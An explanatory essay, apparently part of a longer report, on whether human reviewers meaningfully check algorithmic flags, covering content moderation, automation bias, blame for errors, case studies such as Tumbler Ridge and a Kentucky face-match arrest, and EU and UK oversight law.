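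Requiring staff to give reasons when they depart from a recommendation helps managers learn where the tool fails, but it also makes disagreeing more work than agreeing. The department could measure the effect by using a new form for a random half of cases that asks for a short reason whether officials accept or reject the recommendation, and keeping the old form for the rest. If officials accepted 95% of recommendations on the old form and 85% on the new one, the change of form would account for about ten of every 100 decisions. The department would still need a second official to examine those decisions and judge which were right.

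### Content moderation

Social media companies handle more flags than any benefits office, and they have tried many ways of dividing the work between software and people. A large platform typically uses two thresholds. Software automatically removes posts that score above the upper threshold and sends those that score between the two to a moderator. Posts below the lower threshold stay up unless a user reports them. Meta says it orders its queue by how harmful a post could be, how fast it is spreading and how likely it is to break the rules.

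Moderators therefore mainly see posts the software is unsure about, which gives a platform a simple check that most other organisations lack. Suppose 1,000 queued posts have an average score of 60%, and the scores are well calibrated, so that 60% of them break the rules. Careful moderators should remove about 600. If they remove 950, at least 350 of the removals are probably wrong, as in the second of the two offices above. The check fails if the scores are badly calibrated, which they may well be if the company trained its model on the same moderators' decisions.

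Moderators have little time. Billy Perrigo reported in Time in 2022 that Facebook's contractor in Nairobi expected a decision in about 50 seconds. In a 2021 lawsuit against TikTok, a moderator alleged that she and her colleagues had no more than 25 seconds for each video and watched several at once. A moderator can recognise pornography in a few seconds but needs longer to decide whether a post in a regional dialect is a threat or a quotation from a song. An average time per item is therefore little help in detecting rubber-stamping unless the company breaks it down by type of post.

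Companies check moderators mainly by having somebody else review a sample of their decisions. *The Trauma Floor* (Casey Newton, 2019) describes a Facebook contractor in Arizona whose moderators had to agree with auditors at least 95% of the time. Such a target gives moderators a reason to guess what the auditor will say. An auditor who can see the first decision may also defer to it, so auditors should review cases without seeing the flag or the first decision.

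Blind re-review produces some disagreement even when no one is rubber-stamping. If two careful moderators each judge 85% of posts correctly and make their mistakes independently, they will agree on only about 75% of posts. A company should therefore compare the disagreement between moderators and blind reviewers with the disagreement between two blind reviewers. Shared mistakes are harder to find, because two people who misunderstand a dialect in the same way will agree on the wrong answer.

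### How many removals a person sees

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain each removal to the user and to send the explanation to a public database. The platform must declare whether it found the post automatically and whether the decision was fully, partly or not at all automated. Chiara Drolsbach and Nicolas Pröllochs analysed 156 million of these entries in *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (2023). Platforms had used automation to detect and decide most cases, although X reported using none.

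TikTok said in 2025 that automation identifies and takes down more than 85% of the content it removes for breaking its rules. The company isn't rubber-stamping these removals, because it doesn't claim that anyone reviewed the posts first. The database can't show whether rubber-stamping happens in the remaining cases, which make up less than 15%. A platform may report a decision as "not automated" whether a moderator studied the post for five minutes or clicked through it in a second.

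The Act also gives users a right to complain, and forbids platforms from deciding complaints by automated means alone. According to the European Commission, users have challenged about 165 million decisions in this way since 2024, and platforms reversed about 30% of them. That rate is high, but it covers both automatic and human removals, and users don't challenge most decisions.

Users can then go to an independent dispute body. One of these, Appeals Centre Europe, reported in 2025 that it had overturned more than three-quarters of the platform decisions it ruled on. That figure includes cases it decided for the user by default because the platform had not supplied the post, so it partly measures how well platforms cooperate.

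### Fewer moderators

At the start of the pandemic in 2020, YouTube sent many reviewers home and let software remove more videos without them. Removals in the second quarter roughly doubled, to 11.4 million, and the share of appeals that succeeded rose from about 25% to about 50%. This suggests that the reviewers had been catching real mistakes. The increases overstate their contribution, though, because YouTube also chose to remove more borderline videos while they were away.

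Companies are now making a similar change permanently. In August 2025 TikTok put hundreds of British moderation jobs at risk as it moved work to other offices and relied more on AI. Meta announced in March 2026 that it would hand more enforcement to AI systems over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. It said people would still make the most critical decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts.

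If AI takes over the clear cases, the remaining moderators will face a harder mix of posts. Their average time per post should rise, and they should agree with the software less often. If a company's figures for both stay the same after the change, its moderators are probably giving difficult posts the few seconds that used to be enough for easy ones.

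## Who is responsible when a flag is acted on or ignored

When someone acts on a wrong flag or ignores a correct one and harm follows, naming the person who decided isn't enough to show who is to blame. A platform can name a moderator as that person even if it gave them only a few seconds per post. "Responsible" also has several meanings. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* separates legal and moral responsibility from a sense of responsibility, which means thinking ahead about how one's actions may affect other people. A reviewer can lose that sense and still be legally liable, or feel guilty about something that no reviewer could have prevented.

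### Diffusion, many hands, gaps and crumple zones

Four ideas about how responsibility goes wrong are easy to confuse. Suppose that a bank wrongly freezes a customer's account after a flag.

Diffusion of responsibility happens before the harm, when each person feels less bound to act because others could act too. In an experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané (1968), students heard what seemed to be someone having a seizure over an intercom. Of those who thought nobody else was listening, 85% sought help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others could hear it. At the bank, the analyst may skim the file because a supervisor will check it, and the supervisor may skim it because the analyst has already checked it. Adding a second check can then make things worse. If one careful reviewer catches 80% of wrong flags, two equally careful and independent reviewers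 should catch 96%. But if each relaxes and catches only half, together they catch 75%, fewer than the one careful reviewer.

When people look for someone to blame for a bad decision, they sometimes find only small faults by several people. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. For example, a bank might wrongly freeze an account because the developers used slightly old data, a manager cut the time allowed per file, and the analyst overlooked one line of a statement. None of them did enough to deserve much blame.

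A responsibility gap is a more radical idea, because it means that nobody is to blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias proposed it in 2004 for machines that learn. Kiener explains in *AI and Responsibility* that scholars fear a gap when no one had enough control over the system and enough knowledge of it to be morally responsible. The bank's model may have flagged the customer because of a pattern that its developers could not have predicted and the analyst could not have understood.

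In a moral crumple zone, by contrast, one person gets too much of the blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish took the term from cars, whose crumple zones absorb the force of a crash to protect the driver. She argues that the nearest human can similarly absorb the blame, protecting the system and the company behind it. The bank would be using its analyst as a crumple zone if it dismissed her over the frozen account after giving her 90 seconds for the file and no access to the document that explained the deposit.

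Philosophers disagree about whether responsibility gaps exist. *In the loop, out of sync* (2026), a paper on how people assign blame for AI errors, summarises the debate. One side thinks the ordinary standards of negligence and recklessness cover nearly every case. The other replies that nobody can predict what a learning system will do, so nobody can fairly be blamed for it unless people keep the system under suitable control.

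Flag-only systems seem to support the first side. Nobody can predict which customers the invented bank's software will wrongly flag, but the bank can find out that 92% of its flags are wrong. Freezing accounts without a proper check is therefore careless, whatever caused the flag. Kiener also rejects the gap, and argues that AI produces an abundance of responsibility, with many people answerable for the same harm.

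### "A human decided, so a human is responsible"

This argument assumes that the reviewer knew enough to judge the case, could have chosen otherwise, had time to think, and had the authority to make the choice count. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) similarly argues that people who oversee a system are morally responsible if they have enough causal power over it and its effects, suitable knowledge of the situation, and control over their own actions. The argument is reasonable when its four assumptions are true, but in flag review they often aren't.

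HMRC staff lacked the knowledge they needed when they suspended child benefit, because they hadn't seen payroll records. Ignorance is a good excuse for a reviewer who has no reason to think anything is missing, but a weaker one for a reviewer who knows the file is empty and signs anyway. If the former Cigna employees are right, the company's doctors knew they were refusing to pay without checking whether each patient needed the test.

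Nearly every system lets the reviewer reject a flag, but this may not be enough to establish the second premise, because rejecting a flag may only leave the case unresolved or get the reviewer into trouble. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, mention a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers. Many of them did not think risk-assessment tools were especially reliable, but preferred to use them because it reduced their own professional risk. Such pressure partly excuses people, though these professionals still had a choice and made it for a selfish reason.

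A moderator with 25 seconds per video can hardly be at fault for misjudging a difficult one, while the manager who set that target probably had weeks to think about it. Someone other than the reviewer may also have the authority to decide. In Allegheny County, a screener who disagreed with a "mandatory" investigation needed a supervisor to change it. If the supervisor refused, the screener would be responsible for the request but not for the investigation.

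If all four premises hold, the reviewer is responsible, but others may be responsible too. A company that trained its model badly is still at fault even if an analyst was also careless. And where the premises fail for the reviewer, they may well hold for someone more senior. For example, the managers who moved HMRC's payroll check to the end of the process knew that the travel records were unreliable, and they had the authority to wait for experienced staff.

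### Weak and strong automation bias

Jovchevski and colleagues divide automation bias into two types that call for different kinds of blame. In weak automation bias, which they liken to complacency, the reviewer follows the software without checking contrary evidence that is readily available. In strong automation bias, the reviewer considers that evidence but follows the software anyway.

Weak automation bias is a form of negligence. A bank analyst who blocks an account without opening the file means no harm but takes less care than the job requires. Jovchevski and colleagues regard strong automation bias as deference, in which the analyst treats the software's judgement as better simply because it comes from the software. The customer is owed a reason that concerns the customer, and "the system is usually right" isn't one. They consider a life-and-death error of this kind more troubling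 than the same error by a machine with full authority to decide, because the purpose of involving a person was to get human judgement.

An experiment by Rosbach and colleagues has been cited as evidence of strong automation bias. In it, 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 estimates, they switched from their own answer to the AI's, which made the estimate worse in 38 cases and better in 29.

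An expert who feels unsure may be right to trust a good system. Jovchevski and colleagues answer this objection with the example of a loan officer who thinks an applicant with an irregular income is probably creditworthy, but isn't confident. The officer knows that the scoring software learned from data with too few such people, and still defers to its high-risk label. That looks like a fault because the officer knew about this gap in the data, not because the officer changed an answer. The experts who gave way in the 29 good cases did the same thing as those in the 38 bad ones, and it would be odd to blame only the unlucky ones. Strong automation bias seems to deserve serious blame when the reviewer has a specific reason to distrust the flag, and much less when the reviewer is merely unsure.

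Jovchevski and colleagues count evidence as available only if a person with the right expertise could recognise it with reasonable effort. If the workload or the system's design prevents this, more of the blame falls on whoever arranged the work.

But if knowing about contrary evidence makes a mistake more blameworthy, a nervous reviewer has a reason not to open the file. Criminal courts sometimes deal with a similar problem by treating deliberate ignorance as knowledge. An employer could do the same when computer records show that an analyst regularly skips the documents most likely to clear a customer.

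### Whether reviewers feel less responsible

*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested how the number of available choices affects people's sense of responsibility. In a simulation, 274 people watched videos of a delivery drone in ten critical situations and had up to seven seconds each time to choose what it should do. The screen always listed six actions. Depending on the group, participants could select all six, four, two or only one, and software greyed out the rest as unsafe. In the last situation, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated how responsible they felt.

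Those with a single selectable action felt much less responsible than everyone else. The paper's test statistic implies that the number of options accounted for about 36% of the variation in people's ranked answers, which is a large effect. But there was no significant difference between having two options and having six. Participants with one option also felt that they knew less and had done less to cause the crash. (The paper's abstract says that their view of the AI's own responsibility did not change, but its results include a small difference between the groups with one and six options.)

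All participants could also reject every action, but they did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because rejection would not have saved the drone. So the option to reject did not by itself preserve people's sense of responsibility. Most reviewers of flags have two real options, to act or to dismiss the case, and this evidence suggests they would feel about as responsible as people with more options. It also suggests that a reviewer who can only confirm the software's choice would feel less responsible. However, the experiment involved no real harm, and nobody's job depended on the result.

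The group that felt least responsible also made the most accurate decisions, because the software had removed every wrong answer. Faas and colleagues therefore question whether the law should require human oversight when the person adds little and feels little responsibility.

Making people answerable for their decisions can improve those decisions, depending on what they have to answer for. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a later flight-task study by Skitka's group, in which participants who had to account for their overall performance or accuracy made fewer errors of both commission and omission than those who had to account only for keeping the marker on target, or for nothing. A bank that judges its analysts on how fast they clear alerts puts them in a position similar to that of the participants who answered only for the marker. In the hiring experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, however,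 stressing people's responsibility made no significant difference.

### Whom other people blame

Others partly excuse people who follow advice. Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, had people choose between keeping 100 points for themselves and keeping 60 while a charity got 40, with points worth real money. Another 633 people could then spend up to 20 of their own points to punish each choice. They spent an average of 5.41 points punishing someone who had been selfish without advice, and 4.34, about a fifth less, punishing someone who had followed advice to be selfish. They spent 6.12 punishing someone who had been selfish despite advice to be generous.

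The punishment was the same whether the advice came from an AI or a person. But evaluators held selfish people more responsible after AI advice than after human advice, which suggests that it is harder to shift blame to a machine than to a colleague.

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer effect of the same kind. In four studies with about 1,800 participants, a two-member team at a bank made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against loan applicants, and it was unclear which member had caused it. Participants rated the human member 7 to 14 points more responsible on a 100-point scale when the other member was an AI rather than a second human, a difference of 0.24 to 0.71 standard deviations. The effect appeared even when participants imagined themselves as the human member, although people usually try to shift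 blame away from themselves.

This result and the drone experiment's seem to conflict, but both make sense if people assign responsibility to whoever seems free to choose. Nyilasy and colleagues found that participants saw the AI as less autonomous than a human colleague, which helped explain the effect. In the drone experiment, the people watching the drone lacked autonomy when only one action was selectable. The bank studies were not preregistered, and they describe teammates with identical tasks, not a reviewer checking a machine's flags.

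*In the loop, out of sync* comes closer to testing for a crumple zone. In its two experiments, 780 people read about a hospital's AI system that wrongly gave low priority to a patient, who then died, and rated the responsibility of the AI, the nurse operating it, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital's board. Whether the nurse had to authorise each decision or could only step in made little difference to the ratings, but ratings of the nurse were very different (by more than 1.39 standard deviations) when the nurse had no part in the decision.

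The second experiment also varied whether the hospital had designed the system properly, meaning that it responded to the considerations staff thought important and that someone understood its limits. People held the IT staff and the board more responsible when the design was bad, though design accounted for only 2% to 3% of the variation in those ratings. It made no significant difference to how responsible they held the nurse who had to work with the system.

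Whether jurors blame a doctor for dismissing a correct flag may depend on how the doctor used the AI. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a study of 282 mock jurors, who read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed on a scan that an AI had correctly flagged as abnormal. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the flag, nearly 75% found a failure in the duty of care. The share fell to 53% when the radiologist had also read the scan once before seeing the AI's result, although the mistake and the injury were the same.

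Jurors also become more lenient toward the radiologist when they learn how often the software is wrong. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an earlier study by the same team in which both the AI and the radiologist missed the bleed. Half of the participants sided with the patient, but only a third did when they were told what share of the AI's all-clear results were wrong.

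In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked Americans and Germans to judge a doctor whose patient came to harm after chemotherapy. The doctor gave either a standard or a non-standard dose, and had either followed or rejected an AI's advice. The table gives the 1,202 American participants' average ratings of how reasonable the doctor's decision was, from 1 to 7.

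| Dose the doctor gave | AI had recommended this dose | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Non-standard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

For either dose, the AI's agreement raised ratings by 0.42 points, or about a quarter of a standard deviation. The pattern was less regular among the Germans, but German doctors and laypeople also thought accepting advice to give the standard dose was more reasonable than rejecting it.

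In these experiments, a mistake made against the software's advice looked worse than the same mistake made with it, which gives reviewers a selfish reason to agree with the software. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers on the radiology study, says that this pushes radiologists not to disagree with AI, and that patients then suffer anxiety and needless follow-up tests. But the people harmed in the scenarios were all patients, and jurors might be harder on a reviewer who followed a wrong flag and had an innocent person jailed.

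### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before shooting herself, according to *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (Chiang, 2026).

In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI confirmed that it had shut down a ChatGPT account belonging to the Tumbler Ridge shooter in June 2025 for breaking its usage policy. It did not tell the police at the time. According to The Gentle Light, a news aggregator, the company said that the activity had not met its threshold of an "imminent" threat, and that it contacted the police after the shooting. The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised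 to the town for not reporting the account.

How OpenAI reached its decision is in dispute. Families and victims filed seven lawsuits in April 2026, and teachers, students and others who were at the school filed another 30 in September. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's software flagged the account for "gun violence activity and attack planning", that an internal safety team reviewed the chats and recommended telling the police, and that company leaders vetoed this to protect the company's reputation. They also say the attacker simply opened a new account. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports the claim that the veto came from the global affairs team under Chris Lehane.

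OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told reporters that it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had any part in the original decision about a referral, or that the company's investigators report to him. Kwon also called it "completely untrue" that the people who make these decisions don't prioritise safety. On 18 September OpenAI filed dozens of motions asking the court to dismiss the lawsuits (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). Within days British Columbia had also sued the company (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

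If the allegations are true, the software worked and the reviewers did their jobs. The reviewers knew enough to act but lacked the authority, so the blame would belong to the leaders who overruled them, and neither automation bias nor alert fatigue would have contributed. If OpenAI's account is true, somebody still decided not to refer the case to the police. An employee who correctly applied a rule to refer only imminent threats would share the responsibility with whoever wrote the rule.

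The decision may have been harder than it looks in hindsight. Judging it fairly would require knowing how many other accounts OpenAI had banned for similar chats, how many of those users went on to hurt anyone, and what the police could have done with a tip eight months before the attack.

OpenAI has since changed its policy. The Logic, a Canadian news site, quotes the company's statement that it would report the same account to the police if it discovered it today. According to Engadget's *OpenAI will notify authorities of credible threats*, the company promised to report threats even when the user names no target or time. Global News reports that it also told the Canadian government it would keep revising its criteria and work on being open about its reports to the police. The change doesn't prove that the earlier decision was negligent, since people can learn from a disaster they could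 not have foreseen. Under the new policy, OpenAI will also send the police more wrong flags, and it will bear some responsibility for what happens to the users it wrongly reports.

### Baltimore County

A wrong flag can lead armed officers to a child even after a reviewer has rejected it, as happened in Maryland. On the evening of 20 October 2025, a 16-year-old was sitting with a bag of crisps outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County after football practice. Software from the company Omnilert, which looks for guns in the school's camera footage, flagged him as possibly armed. The school district's security staff checked the images, saw no gun and cancelled the alert.

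The principal had missed the cancellation and reported the alert to the police officer assigned to the school, who called the local station for help. Several officers arrived with guns drawn, handcuffed the boy and searched him, but found no weapon. Omnilert said its system had worked as intended, because it is meant to raise possible threats for people to check. The school superintendent defended it in similar terms.

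Omnilert had a point if "the system" means only the software and the security staff who review its flags, because the reviewers quickly and correctly overrode a wrong flag. But the alert had also reached someone who could act on it without waiting for them, so two people made separate decisions with different information.

This is close to a textbook case of the problem of many hands. The principal should have checked whether the alert was still active, but ignoring a possible gun at a school would have been a far worse mistake. The school's officer passed on what he had heard from a principal he had reason to trust. The officers who came had been told about a gun and had seconds to react, though they had to decide how much force to use. Each may also have assumed that someone earlier had verified the alert, which would be diffusion of responsibility, but nobody has shown this.

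The principal is the obvious candidate for the crumple zone, because her mistake is the only one that is easy to describe. Whoever set up the alerts had more time to prevent the error than anyone involved that evening. They could have made cancellations as hard to miss as alerts, or withheld each alert from the principal until the security staff had confirmed it, which would have briefly delayed the response to a real gun.

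### The Kentucky face match

In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky considered how far a police officer can rely on a flag. Police in Florence had arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of check fraud, after facial recognition software matched him to the suspect. Prosecutors dropped the charges the next year, when he showed he had not been at the bank. He is suing the detective, Ryan Kilmer, for false arrest and malicious prosecution.

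ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the case, writing that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also refused at this stage to grant the detective qualified immunity, which protects American officials from being sued for damages unless they violated a clearly established right. Kilmer had argued that Osorio had not shown such a violation.

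The ruling does not establish that Kilmer did anything wrong, and he denies that he did. When a defendant asks a court to dismiss a case this early, the judge generally assumes that the plaintiff's account is true. Kilmer can still contest the facts and may raise immunity again.

If Osorio's account is right, the four premises fit the detective well. He was investigating a past fraud, so he presumably had time to look for other evidence, and he could have declined to seek an arrest. According to the complaint, department policy treated a face match as only a lead, which could not establish identity by itself. The complaint alleges that he "failed to completely and adequately investigate or verify" who the suspect was. That would be weak automation bias, because he didn't look for the evidence that later cleared Osorio. The facts alleged in Robert Dillon's lawsuit over his arrest in Florida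 fit the strong type instead, because the officer had contrary evidence in hand.

The police needed a warrant, so another person had to approve the arrest. Meredith saw "good reason" to think that Kilmer would not have got one if he had fully explained how he identified Osorio. The person who approves a warrant can't correct a mistake that the application conceals, so the approval does little to reduce the detective's responsibility.

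The department's policy makes the detective look worse, since he allegedly broke it, and makes the department look better. That is fair if the department trained its detectives to corroborate matches and checked that they did. If it routinely accepted uncorroborated matches despite the policy, the detective may be both negligent and a crumple zone, shielding his superiors from blame.

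## What makes human review meaningful

A review is meaningful if the reviewer can change the outcome and would do so if the evidence called for it. Whether the reviewer can change the outcome depends mainly on the organisation, which has to meet five conditions.

| Condition | An example of failure | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Independent information | HMRC staff stopped child benefit without seeing payroll records | Ask which document in the file could show that the flag is wrong |
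| Time | Cigna's doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim | Time a careful colleague on the same files |
| Competence | HMRC thought the payroll check too complicated for its temporary staff | Give reviewers cases with known answers |
| Authority | A Spanish police officer can't lower a VioGén risk level | See whether rejected flags stay rejected |
| No penalty for disagreeing | Home Office officials must explain a rejection but not an acceptance | Compare the work each answer takes, and what happens to staff who give it |

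An organisation can't make up for one missing condition for meaningful review by providing more of another. For example, an analyst who has an hour to study a case file still learns nothing from it if the file is empty.

Sterz and colleagues, discussed in the last section, also require "fitting intentions", meaning the reviewer wants to do the job properly. Working conditions also affect this motivation. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), small groups of psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI's grading of 82 test answers in 20 minutes, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

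### A reviewer who always agrees

Suppose all five conditions hold for a bank analyst who has confirmed each of the last 500 flags. Those flags are unlikely to have all been right unless the software is almost perfect. Even if 99% of its flags are right, the chance that 500 in a row are right is less than 1%. For 40 in a row it is about 67%, so a short run of agreement means little. If some of the 500 flags were wrong, the analyst confirmed them either because nothing in the files revealed the mistakes or because the analyst had stopped checking them.

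The five conditions therefore give a reviewer the opportunity to protect people, but they don't show that the reviewer uses it. The bank can test this by planting wrong flags, as described in the section on rubber-stamping. If the analyst rejects those and confirms the 500 real ones, the review is meaningful even though it hasn't changed any outcomes, because it can help protect people if the software gets worse.

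Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) use a stricter standard in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judging oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By that standard, the analyst has achieved nothing yet. The looser standard suits a customer who wants to know whether somebody properly examined the case, but a manager deciding whether to keep paying for reviews needs to know how much harm the reviews prevent.

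Some official guidance warns that if people agree with software too often, regulators should treat the decisions as automated. Turning this into a quota for rejections would be a mistake, because if 990 of 1,000 flags are right and reviewers have to reject 5% of them, they must reject at least 40 correct ones.

### Ben Green's argument

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that governments should stop relying on reviewers to make algorithms safe. Of the 41 policy documents he examined from around the world, 20 restrict decisions that software makes alone, 14 stress that staff keep their discretion, and 7 call for "meaningful" human input without defining it precisely.

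Green's first premise is that people can't do what these policies expect of them. They follow wrong advice from software and reject good advice, and judges often override risk scores in ways that make decisions harsher and less equal. He thinks the task itself is partly to blame. An agency adopts software because the software predicts better than the staff, and then asks the same staff to catch the software's mistakes, which is harder than making the prediction themselves.

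The evidence is more mixed than this premise suggests. Green cites the London face recognition trials, where officers believed about three times as many alerts as turned out to be correct. But they seem to have rejected about half of the wrong alerts. Green acknowledges that call screeners in Allegheny County corrected many faulty scores. The Colorado trial, published after his article, suggests that teams with a score made better choices than teams without one.

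A reviewer also doesn't have to predict better than the software; they only need relevant information that it lacks. With a single payslip, a reviewer can clear a customer whom an excellent model flagged. HIIG similarly concluded from a case study of lending that human judgement is indispensable in ambiguous cases. Green argues, however, that people who see a score give too much weight to whatever it measures, and so fail to balance it against other factors. That is a real danger, but he also calls it an open question how far better design could improve oversight. The research shows that reviewers often fail under the conditions they usually get, but it doesn't show that failure is inevitable.

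Green's second premise is that requiring a reviewer makes flawed tools look acceptable and moves the blame to junior staff. His main example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consult the COMPAS risk score when sentencing, as long as they used their discretion. The court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that there is no reason to use scores if they may not change sentences, and that if they may change sentences, the court should have asked whether COMPAS was good enough.

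A defender of the court could reply that a score can be one consideration among several, changing the outcome of a few close cases without deciding any case by itself. This answers the logical objection, but the court still relies on judges to notice when the score is wrong.

Green describes how the police chief in Detroit assigned blame after a face match led to a wrongful arrest. The chief said that "what failed was a horrible investigation", although he had also admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time. The investigation may well have been horrible, but that doesn't excuse his choice to give detectives such an inaccurate tool.

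The best reply to this premise is that if no law required a reviewer, some agencies would drop a bad tool, but others would let it decide alone, as Michigan did with many of its unemployment fraud findings. A court or an inquiry can also blame a careless reviewer without blaming the managers any less. Still, Green is right that when a law regulates only decisions in which no person takes part, agencies have an incentive to add a person, whether or not that person does any good.

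Green concludes that agencies should have to justify an algorithm before they use it. An agency would first write a report explaining why the tool is suitable. Green would rule out some uses entirely, such as facial recognition by the police, and would give software a smaller role the more a decision depends on individual circumstances. The agency would then test how people use the tool, first with members of the public in a laboratory and later with the kind of staff it employs. The public or an elected body would have to approve the report, much as the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, has had to approve surveillance technology since 2018. After adoption, the agency would keep monitoring how staff use the tool.

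This would be expensive, and small agencies might never manage it. Even the Colorado trial, which followed thousands of children, was inconclusive. Laboratory tests are cheaper but may not predict what happens in an office. Public approval may do little for benefit claimants or suspects, who are seldom popular with voters. The rule would also hold software to a standard that unaided staff have never had to meet, although Green points out that an agency that rejects an algorithm can still make other changes.

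Under a cheaper version, an agency could introduce a tool for a random half of its cases, but would have to publish the results after a fixed period and withdraw the tool if it did not help. Green's first premise is too strong, but his conclusion does not depend on it. If reviewers succeed in some offices and fail in others, an agency can't assume that its own will succeed.

### What the law requires

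Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, reviewers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The system must also enable them "to remain aware" of automation bias. Article 26 adds that the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article sets a minimum time per case or requires anyone to measure how many errors the reviewers catch.

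Reviewers who know about automation bias can still be affected by it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains that this bias is also hard to prove, because often nobody knows what an unbiased reviewer would have decided. In hiring, for example, the software's provider and the employer may disagree about what counts as fair. The article concludes that expert testimony is the only workable proof for now. That seems too pessimistic for flags with a factual answer, such as whether a claimant has left the country. Planting test cases with wrong flags can show that an office tends to accept such errors, though not that automation bias caused a particular decision. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) warns that traditional compliance testing can't easily deal with Article 14 of the AI Act.

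The Act is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But EU or national lawmakers can exempt police, border and asylum authorities if they consider the requirement disproportionate, even though a wrong match can lead police to arrest someone.

None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits, hiring and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already in use by then are covered only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private employer could therefore keep an old hiring tool outside the rules for years. The regulation also softened a duty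 already in force, so organisations must now support their staff's knowledge of AI rather than ensure it.

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had been published by then.

British law applies its test to the decision rather than the software's design. If a significant decision lacks "meaningful human involvement", the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gives the person affected the right to be told about it, comment on it, contest it and have a human intervene. The Act doesn't list what makes involvement meaningful, but anyone assessing it must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, and ministers can add detail through regulations.

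The Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, had already used the word in its 2020 guidance on the earlier law. Green quotes the guidance's warning that a decision does not escape the rules "just because a human has 'rubber-stamped' it". The regulator expected reviewers to have the authority and competence to override the software, and to weigh its output against all the other available information. These expectations cover three of the five conditions fairly directly. They arguably cover time as well, since a reviewer with 20 seconds per case could hardly weigh all the information.

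### The hiring and lending experiment

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, tested whether reviewers would stop a biased AI from discriminating. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to.

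The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and played a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. The professionals earned more if they chose people who had done well at the sums or had repaid more. About a third decided alone, a third got advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third from a "generic" AI that used both. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a smaller extent, Germans. The researchers told its users that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and showed them how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade.

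The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic, biased one. Without AI, they tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair AI, they still favoured Germans but no longer favoured women. With the generic AI, they discriminated against women and Italians. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's summary, concludes that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

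The professionals often went against the AI's advice. Even when the AI graded one applicant much higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and they would have earned more by always following either AI. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion. The biased advice influenced each choice only weakly, but always in the same direction, so it changed the overall result.

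The experiment can't show whether the professionals failed to notice the bias or decided to put up with it. Their pay depended on choosing productive applicants, not on treating people equally. In later interviews with 13 of them, participants said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI. An employer that rewards staff only for picking profitable customers shouldn't expect them to act as a check on discrimination. The experiment took place online with small sums of money, so real lending decisions might turn out differently.

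### Changing how a reviewer decides

The remedy with the best laboratory support is to ask reviewers to judge a case before they see the score. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested designs of this kind on 199 people in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) and found that they reduced overreliance on wrong advice more than simple explanations did. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, so reviewers may resist them. Nobody seems to have run a comparable trial in a benefits office or a bank.

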